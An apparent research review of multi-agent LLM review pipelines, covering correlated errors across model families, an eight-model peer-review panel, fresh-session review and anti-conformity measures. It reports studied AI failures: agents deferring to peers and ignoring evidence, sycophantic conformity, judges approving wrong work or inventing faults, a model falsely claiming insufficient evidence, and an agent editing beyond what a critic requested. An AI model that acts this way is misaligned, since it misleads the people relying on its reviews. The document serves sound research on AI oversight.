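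The 88% has the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 runs contain an error and evidence against it, and agents use the evidence and succeed in 800 of them. A study of only the 200 failures would find that agents never used the evidence, although they used it in 80% of all the runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has the same weakness because it examined only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It traces those failures to premature consensus, ignored corrections and unsuccessful recovery as well as incorrect reasoning.

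A comparison with successful runs is available for incorrect verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that carry out investigations, applied the MAST labels to both kinds of run:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

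Incorrect verification is clearly associated with failure, but it also appeared in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs. Finding it in a log multiplies the odds that the run failed by only 1.9 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 4.7 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Wang and colleagues did not have humans check Claude's annotations. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that model judges can agree on whether a run succeeded but disagree on the type of failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the Who&When collection, found that automatic methods are better at identifying which agents are most often at fault across many runs than at assigning blame in a single run. The totals are therefore probably more reliable than any one record, unless the annotator has a consistent bias. Hindsight could cause such a bias, because contrary evidence is easier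 to spot in the log of a run known to have failed.

Software crashes also cut some runs short. In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the system printed a final answer that no agent had produced, usually because a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the orchestrator. The agents in those runs could not act on the evidence later. The collections date from 2025, so the systems are also well behind current ones.

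Even where agents had time to act, they may have failed to do so for reasons other than deference. An agent may overlook one line in a long log or fail to see what it implies, which could explain many of the 41 runs in which no agent mentioned the evidence. The 19 runs in which an agent acknowledged the evidence look more like deference. Rerunning the verifier without the earlier agent's claim would help to show whether deference was the cause.

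Claude also judged which safeguards could have addressed each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have helped in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task in 67%, and a fresh check of beliefs against the environment in 43%. Returning the agents to a saved earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the agents would have repeated the error because it was in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping. Nobody reran the tasks with these safeguards, and a judge that can see the evidence may still disregard it, as the gym verifier did.

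### A panel of eight AI reviewers

If one reviewer overlooks the evidence, others may notice it, provided they overlook different things. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The panel had up to eight models from different families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The researchers compared the models with the human record at the stages of independent review, author rebuttal, discussion and the area chair's decision.

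Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers' scores agreed with each other, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. Adding more models helped surprisingly little. All eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised.

After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Agents in the debate experiments converged similarly. The reviewers' shared errors persisted through the rebuttal, discussion and final decision.

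In a separate test, nine models acted as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. All nine voted to accept one rejected paper after reading its AI reviews, but a majority voted to reject it after reading the original human reviews.

This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conference had those reviews when it made its decision. A model that follows them will tend to match the conference's decision even where the reviews are mistaken. The gap between 11.2% and 5.8% therefore probably overstates how much worse the AI reviews were.

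Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, drawing attention to missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores, though a remedy could have done one without the other, for instance by making the reviewers disagree more without making them more accurate. Discouraging conformity can only address errors that spread from one reviewer to another, not mistakes that every model would have made alone.

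### How eight reviewers can count as fewer than three

Averaging several scores cancels errors that point in different directions. It does not cancel errors that reviewers share. Correlation measures this sharing: at 0 one reviewer's error says nothing about another's, and at 1 they rise and fall together. If *n* reviewers are equally accurate and any two have errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

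*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers of the same quality. The table applies the formula to some invented correlations.

| Correlation between errors | Eight reviewers are worth | Upper limit with any number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | None |
| 0.10 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 0.33 | 2.4 | 3 |

A correlation of roughly 0.25 to 0.33 would thus be enough to produce the panel's result if each model were as good as one human reviewer and the humans erred independently. Human reviewers' errors are also correlated, but the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. In the table's last row, adding a ninth reviewer or a thousandth makes almost no difference.

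The formula applies to average scores, whereas a flaw gets onto a list of weaknesses if just one reviewer notices it. Even with eight chances to notice each flaw, the AI reviewers missed at least a third of the points that human reviewers raised.

### Why models from different makers make the same mistakes

Developers often pick a reviewer model from a different company than the drafter, hoping it will have different blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

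| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42% | 60% |

Coming from the same company raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the first. These effects are small compared with the nearly 30-point gap between the observed rate and random guessing, so most of the overlap remains when the models come from different companies.

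More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Better models may be becoming more alike as they learn from similar data. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since two good models that both give the true answer to a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error.

The overlap affects any model that grades another, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. A strong reviewer checking a weaker drafter will therefore tend to overrate the drafts.

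The main rival explanation is that models fail together because some questions are hard. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), the median agreement between models was 0.498 on a scale where zero means no more overlap than their individual failure rates would produce by chance. After Zinner fitted a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, the median remaining correlation between two models' failures was −0.018, which is close to zero.

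That result weakens the case for a hidden defect common to all models, but doesn't rule one out. The statistical model estimates each question's difficulty from the language models' own results. If all of them misread a certain kind of table, questions with such tables would count as difficult, and the adjustment for difficulty would hide the shared defect. Difficulty is also a better explanation for two models both getting a question wrong than for their choosing the same wrong answer from ten options, unless one wrong answer is especially tempting.

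In a further test with ten models and 1,500 new questions, Zinner found a small remaining correlation of about 0.07 between model families. The groups of models that failed together had almost no relation to the companies that made them, so the number of companies represented in a panel is a poor measure of its independence.

Errors that are hard for every reviewer harm a pipeline nearly as much as a defect the reviewers share. In an invented example, half of the wrong drafts contain an easy error, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and half contain a hard one, which each catches 30% of the time. Each reviewer therefore catches 60% of wrong drafts overall. If the reviewers are otherwise independent, about 2.9% of wrong drafts would get past all eight of them, compared with only 0.07% if every error were equally hard and each reviewer still caught 60%. The gap arises because the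 extra reviewers mostly recheck easy errors that someone has already caught.

Reviewers in a pipeline also read the same draft, which can make them fail together even if they have little else in common. A follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026), asked eight model set-ups to repair corrupted inputs. When each received its own randomly chosen corruption, all eight failed on 4.59% of items. When all received the same corruption, all eight failed on 6.98%. The average failure rate rose only from 59.23% to 59.91%, so a developer tracking only that average would have missed the increase in shared failures. The finding is suggestive, because the study did not meet all the criteria it had set in advance for confirming it.

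### Human agreement as a standard

The panel study treats human judgments as the standard, but these are noisy. Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM* that up to 23% of acceptance decisions at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, may depend on which reviewers a paper gets. The panel study's main measure of missed weaknesses also gives no credit for problems that only the AI reviewers raised, even a fatal flaw that every human overlooked.

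Noise in human ratings can also make models look better than they are. When human raters disagree, researchers often pool their ratings into one label and test how well a model matches it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of judges of software documentation, found that this often makes a model appear to match or surpass humans. Pooling removes some of the individual raters' quirks, so the pooled label is easier to match than one person's rating. To show that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, researchers need to compare the model and the human raters against the same target.

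Reviews filed as human may also contain AI writing. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in both their criticisms and their wording, but could not establish how much of the change came from reviewers using language models. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026 and found a "hivemind effect", in which AI reviewers agreed too much both about a single paper and across papers. If some reviews filed as human come from the same models as an AI panel, the panel will look closer to human opinion than it is.

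Some researchers think AI reviews are already better than human ones. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged to be unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. The paper also cites two earlier comparisons that disagree with each other. Human reviewers of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. These results are compatible with the panel's weak performance, because a review can be excellent and still add little to another that makes the same points.

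Planting errors in articles makes it possible to test AI reviewers without using human judgments as the standard. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and then review copies that each contained one planted flaw in method or statistics. Individual models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. In 605 of 800 reviews of the unaltered articles, the models recommended major revision or rejection. Some of these recommendations may be justified, since the articles may have real problems, but one model recommended major revision or rejection for every article.

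The four models differed widely in harshness, and the most lenient recommended major revision or rejection for only 17.5% of the articles. This difference isn't evidence of the independence that the panel of eight lacked, because correlation ignores constant differences in harshness. One reviewer can score every paper two points lower than another and still overrate the same papers. A developer who sees two reviewers reach opposite verdicts therefore can't conclude that they would miss different errors. To find out, the developer has to compare their mistakes on drafts whose errors are known.

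## Trials of ways to let a reviewer revise or reject

The instruction "Keep the conclusions and tone unchanged" in the clinic refiner's prompt also limits the model's tendency to rewrite sound text. A developer who deletes it should therefore add an instruction that protects the wording but allows objections to the content.

### A prompt that allows a verdict

An invented replacement might read:

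> Improve the clarity and flow of the report below. Leave wording alone unless it is unclear. Check each conclusion, and the figures behind it, against the attached table. Begin with one verdict:
>
> - Accept: the table supports the conclusions.
> - Revise: the table shows an error that you can correct. Correct it and every claim that depends on it.
> - Reject: a conclusion is wrong and editing cannot repair it.
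> - Insufficient evidence: the table does not show whether a conclusion is right.
>
> Give your reason and quote the figures that support it. After the text, list every claim you changed.

The right verdict on the clinic report is "revise", and the log of changed claims might look like this:

| Old claim | New claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waits fell by 41% | Waits fell by 14% | The table gives 50 days before and 43 after |
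| Five more clinics should follow | The fall alone does not justify five more clinics | The recommendation relied on the 41% |

The four verdicts and the log are design suggestions, but researchers have tested some of the ideas behind them. Permission to disagree seems to do little by itself. In the peer-review simulation by Xie and colleagues, telling the program chair to decide independently lowered its agreement with the area chair only from 99% to 95%.

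Asking for evidence helps somewhat. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, numbered the sentences of a source text and required a judge to cite one for each complaint. False complaints fell by about 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88.

The log could become a formality. When Yang and colleagues required a solver to acknowledge each critique, the solver acted on fewer of them. A program can guard against this by comparing the two texts and flagging any changed number missing from the log.

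A model can also misuse "insufficient evidence". In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs, but flagged the error once it could read the passages. A reviewer therefore has to check a verdict of "insufficient evidence" against the source, like any other verdict.

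When part of a text must not change, code can enforce the rule more reliably than a prompt. *Procedura* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds 3D models of machines by writing a program for each part. Before building starts, a reviewer checks the list of parts. It may add a part or sharpen a description, but the software blocks it from merging, removing, renaming or reordering parts. This prevents the reviewer from simplifying away detail, but also from deleting a part that should not be there.

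### Errors that block a draft and suggestions that don't

A pipeline also needs a rule for which objections require a draft to be revised. *CAF-Gen* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) uses one in a system that adds detail to maps of the claims, premises and links between them in persuasive essays. A creator agent adds features such as the type of each argument, for example an argument from expert opinion. A reviewer agent then checks the draft against a checklist and labels each comment as an error, a warning, a suggestion, information or acceptance. The draft goes back to the creator if it receives any errors or warnings, and otherwise it passes. Both agents are Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the loop stops after five rounds.

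In the clinic report, a figure that contradicts the table would count as an error, and a repeated paragraph would count as a suggestion. The method depends on the model choosing the right label. One of Kaliutau's judges noticed that "often" had become "always" but called the change minor and approved the passage.

The reviewer accepted 34.6% of 402 essays as first drafts and 91.3% by the end of the loop, after an average of 2.35 rounds. Baba and Chudziak take this rise as evidence that the loop improves quality, but the figures are the reviewer's own approval rates, and there is no large answer key for the features that the creator adds.

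Approvals would rise even if the drafts never improved. Suppose a reviewer accepts any draft with a probability of 34.6%, whatever its quality. The chance that it accepts one within five rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.346)<sup>5</sup> = 88%

and the accepted essays would take 2.2 rounds on average. Both numbers are close to the real ones. This does not mean that the reviewer was guessing, but acceptance rates alone can't distinguish a loop that fixes errors from one that keeps asking until the reviewer says yes.

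Baba and Chudziak also compared the first and final drafts of ten essays themselves and found the final one better every time. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The accepted maps kept 99.1% of the original links between statements, and about a third of their links were new. Some of the new links made implicit reasoning explicit, and others were redundant. The reviewer was sometimes too strict about debatable points, and Baba and Chudziak suggest adding an arbiter for these. They did not compare the system with a version that treats every comment as blocking, so it is unknown how much the labels help.

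### Hiding the verdict but showing the evidence

Kapetanovic and colleagues used a plain prompt that amounted to a blind review. It avoided the influence of leftover scores, while a warning to ignore the scores removed only part of that influence. Blind review fails when the developer also hides the evidence from the reviewer.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, with and without a source text, on claims that the source either supports or does not. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source, even though the most expensive one cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

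Feedback from a judge without the evidence can also make a text worse. In a test of instruction following, Kumar and colleagues measured how many of a task's constraints a model's answers met:

| What the model received before revising | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first answer, no revision) | 84% |
| Comments from a judge that had not seen the task | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
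| An exact list of the constraints it had failed | 90% |

Each further round of comments from the uninformed judge lowered the result again. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much harm. A pipeline's reviewer could easily miss the constraints too if they are in another agent's prompt.

In the third row, a bare request to revise produced half the improvement that a perfect list of faults did, so a before-and-after comparison can include gains that the reviewer did not cause. CAF-Gen did not use a bare request as a control.

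The reviewer does not need the whole source. With only the 11% of the source most relevant to the draft's claims, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Extra material can also do harm, even if it is correct. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct reference summary along with a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. It may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. If so, showing a reviewer the previously approved version of a report could also reduce the reviewer's precision.

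### Answering before reading the draft

In Chain-of-Verification, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and then revises the draft. In the factored form, the model answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft, so it cannot copy mistakes from it.

For the clinic report, a suitable question is "What was the average wait before and after the clinic opened?", because "Did waits fall by 41%?" would repeat the draft's claim in the prompt. The 2023 method relied on information the model had learned in training, so the same error could appear in both the draft and the check. A pipeline can avoid this by supplying the table with each question.

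A reviewer can also solve the whole problem before it sees the draft. This takes about as much work as drafting again, and the reviewer's answer is better used to flag possible errors than to correct them. Suppose a drafter and a reviewer each get 80% of figures right, err independently and never make the same mistake. They agree on 64% of the figures, all of them correct. Only the reviewer is right on 16%, only the drafter on another 16%, and neither on 4%. Replacing the draft's figures with the reviewer's would therefore introduce as many errors as it fixed, so someone should check the source when the two disagree. Real models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a figure is correct than it is in this example.

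### Reviewing in a fresh session

A fresh session removes the conversation that produced the draft. This may help because models have a blind spot for errors in their own replies, which Tsui measured at 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts). The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. F1 combines the table's other two measures and is high only when both are high.

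| Review | Findings that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh review of the text alone clearly outperformed a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but it did not clearly outperform a single review there (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but Song later excluded one run after finding that 92% of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

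Even the clear result has other possible explanations. The reviews in the original session were in Korean and the fresh ones were in English. The model writing the second review could also see the first, so it may have looked for new points instead of repeating correct ones, which would have lowered that review's score. The experiment supports using a fresh session for a repeat review, but not the broader claim that models review better without the history.

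A fresh session can also remove information that the reviewer needs. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested a Google workflow in which one agent, the elephant, develops a software design in a long conversation with a person. Fresh agents, the goldfish, then review the design document without having seen the conversation.

Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents and gave each document a scripted drafting conversation. In one conversation, the developer asks for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document says five minutes. A reader who hasn't seen the conversation can understand the document and still approve the wrong design. Claude Opus reviewed every document in a fresh session, with and without the conversation.

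| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| The document omits an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts a requirement that only the conversation states | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The error is visible in the document itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

Seeing the conversation helped the reviewer find many more defects, but made no measurable difference to how well it found those visible without it. This weakens the case for hiding the history, but Farrag's transcripts recorded the correct decisions, whereas the clinic drafter's conversation would contain the misread table and perhaps an argument for opening five clinics. A developer could send the fresh reviewer a list of the agreed requirements without the drafter's reasoning, although Farrag did not test this.

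Extra stages did not help. The workflow's plugin, which runs five review stages and combines their reports, found 44.9% of the planted defects and took 9.0 minutes per document. A single fresh review found 50.4% in 1.8 minutes. Pooling three single reviews found 54.4% and still took less time than the plugin. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that adding a reviewer from another model family caught more errors than a second review by the same model.

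### Separating the critic from the fixer

Procedura separates diagnosing a fault from repairing it. After the first build, a critic compares rendered images of the 3D model with a reference picture and lists the problems by severity. A fixer then makes one edit. Both run on the same underlying model, but the critic has its own prompt and sees the program without the fixer's conversation.

Software locks editing until the critic gives a diagnosis, and each diagnosis allows exactly one edit. The critic must see up-to-date images before it can diagnose again. In a version without this lock, the agent made 15 edits after only two diagnoses. Developers of text pipelines could use a similar lock to stop a refiner from making a series of changes that no reviewer asked for.

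Removing the refinement stage lowered the average quality score on 36 objects from 0.828 to 0.800. Lin and colleagues regard separating the critic from the fixer as the stage's defining choice, but they did not test a version in which one conversation does both jobs. The drop could therefore come from losing the extra work, the lock or the automatic check for loose parts. The critic's review is also not blind, because the critic sees a record of earlier problems.

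How the pipeline labels a critique may also matter. *Who Flips?* (2026), a study of seven models, reports that models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed a counterargument to their own earlier output than when the same counterargument had no label. Such a label would make a refiner more likely to accept a critique whether or not the critique was right.

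### Reporting what failed

With evidence from outside the conversation, a pipeline need not rely on one model's opinion of another. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured the value of such evidence for coding agents. They turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests grade every step, but the agent never sees the results.

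Ten agents completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests but, on average, finished only 51% of the chains with all tests passing. Unnoticed mistakes contributed heavily, since a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. The second model in a review pipeline is in a similar position when it builds on the clinic drafter's 41%.

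Cuadron and Gupta then added one message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, and gave the agent one chance to repair the code. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual agents. Starting again from the same code without the message did not help. The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain and raised by 3 to 9 points the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test.

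Repeating the message had diminishing returns. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the share of failures repaired rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than three points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying that something was wrong. As with the automatic recomputation of numbers, identifying the specific fault helped more than objecting again.

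Unlike most real reviewers, the hidden tests were always right, so Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random to see how much false alarms matter. Rejecting one in ten lowered completion by at most two points, while rejecting half cancelled most of the benefit. About 98% of the needless repairs left the code working. A coding agent can rerun its own tests before it changes anything, but a refiner working on prose may have no comparable check.

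Model reviewers were a poor substitute for the tests. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 pieces of code, half of them correct. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the other three, which were stricter, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No model rejected wrong code more than about 15 percentage points more often than correct code.

Approval from such a reviewer is weak evidence that a submission is right. If 80% of submissions are right, and the reviewer accepts 95% of those and 80% of the wrong ones, its approval raises the chance that a submission is right from 80% to 83%. The agents that wrote the wrong code in this test had already mistaken it for correct code, so the reviewers would probably do better on ordinary mistakes.

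### Measures against conformity

Other methods try to keep agents from agreeing too easily. ConsensAgent, a system by Pitre and colleagues, checks debates for three warning signs: agents repeat their answers without reaching agreement, swap answers, or adopt another agent's answer with a nearly identical explanation. If any of these occurs, a fine-tuned GPT-4o rewrites the question, and the agents continue with the new wording.

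The rewriting accounts for much of the gain. A mixed group of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4o agents scored 80% on questions with several constraints and 77% on trivia with the rewriting, compared with 63% and 43% without it. Sycophancy also fell by 7% to 30% by Pitre and colleagues' measure.

A better question can raise accuracy without making agents more independent. Pitre and colleagues trained the question rewriter on rewritten questions from a model that could see the correct answers. One question in the paper asks whether it was ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine. The rewritten version includes instructions to consider the damage to the machine and whether the action shows negligence, which points towards the answer. Testing the rewritten questions on a single agent would show how much of the gain depends on the debate.

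Pitre and colleagues report that ConsensAgent beat every alternative, but its best score on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts, was 61%, below the 63% that GPT-4o scored alone with five examples. The method also assumes that each question has one right answer. A polishing pipeline couldn't use the copying trigger unchanged, because a refiner is supposed to return a text that closely resembles the draft.

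Kasprova and colleagues instead told agents which of their peers were sycophantic. They first measured how often each of six small Llama and Qwen models endorsed a user's false claim that it would not otherwise endorse. When the models discussed a new claim, each received its peers' verdicts and a label rating each peer from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The labels raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points, and by 14 points on 15 other subjects. This method requires no retraining and adds only a few lines to the prompt.

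These gains come from a test in which the user's claim was always wrong, so an agent that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 100%. The labels may have helped agents identify reliable peers, but they may also have made agents more suspicious of the user. Random labels also generally reduced agreement with the user, though by less, which suggests that suspicion played some part. The test would need to include true claims to measure how often agents wrongly disagree with the user.

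A simpler option is to remove the markers that let agents tell their own answers from their peers', as Choi, Zhu and Li (2026) did in *When Identity Skews Debate*. According to Song, the gap between one model's tendency to follow a peer and its tendency to stick with its own answer fell from 0.608 to 0.024. Treating all answers equally helps only if the agent's own answer did not deserve more weight. On the panel of eight AI reviewers, none of six remedies both restored independent judgment and improved the scores.

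### Training reviewers and involving people

Training could improve a reviewer more deeply than a prompt could. Luo et al. and Tsui improved small models by training them on examples of corrections, but those models learned to correct their own work. A separate critic also has to leave other models' correct work alone, so its training needs sound drafts as well as flawed ones. A critic rewarded only for catching errors could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

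Sending a case to a person makes sense when the agents can't settle it. CAF-Gen's reviewer still rejected about 35 of the 402 essays after five rounds, and these would be natural candidates for human review. Baba and Chudziak are developing a version with human checks but have not yet reported results.

Procedura lets its agent end the loop by giving up at any time, but the software blocks it from declaring success while the 3D model has visibly detached parts. A review pipeline could likewise let a refiner report failure freely but require evidence before it marks an objection as resolved. Failed cases would then go to a person.

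The amount that person has to read is a practical limit. In Farrag's experiment, a single fresh review produced 23 findings per document, of which about 18 matched no planted defect. Pooling three reviews produced about 69 findings before duplicates were removed. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real problems, but someone has to read them all to find out. Sending only blocking errors, each with the relevant source passage, would reduce the work.

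### Reviewers that invent faults

A reviewer told to look for faults may report some that are not there. In Song's experiment, 21% of the findings from a second review in the same session matched a planted error, compared with 26% from a single review. In another experiment by Song, repeated rounds produced 62% more false findings without catching more errors. Tanveer found that self-review needed 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the reviewer from another model family.

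A reviewer may not need a long list of faults to look for. Farrag's main prompt named the types of defect to look for, and a later version made a general request instead. The reviewer found 62.9% of the omitted decisions with the general prompt and 62.4% with the main prompt. For visible errors, the figures were 84.4% and 88.4%. Telling the judge what the text has to achieve seems more useful. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, stating the requirements reduced false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other information did.

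The harm from an invented fault depends on the refiner. Suppose 95% of drafts are correct and a strict reviewer rejects half of the correct ones. If the refiner spoils 2% of the correct drafts it receives, as in Cuadron and Gupta's false-alarm test, review improves accuracy as long as it repairs more than 19% of the wrong drafts. If the refiner spoils one in six, as in Tanveer's self-review, review lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong draft.
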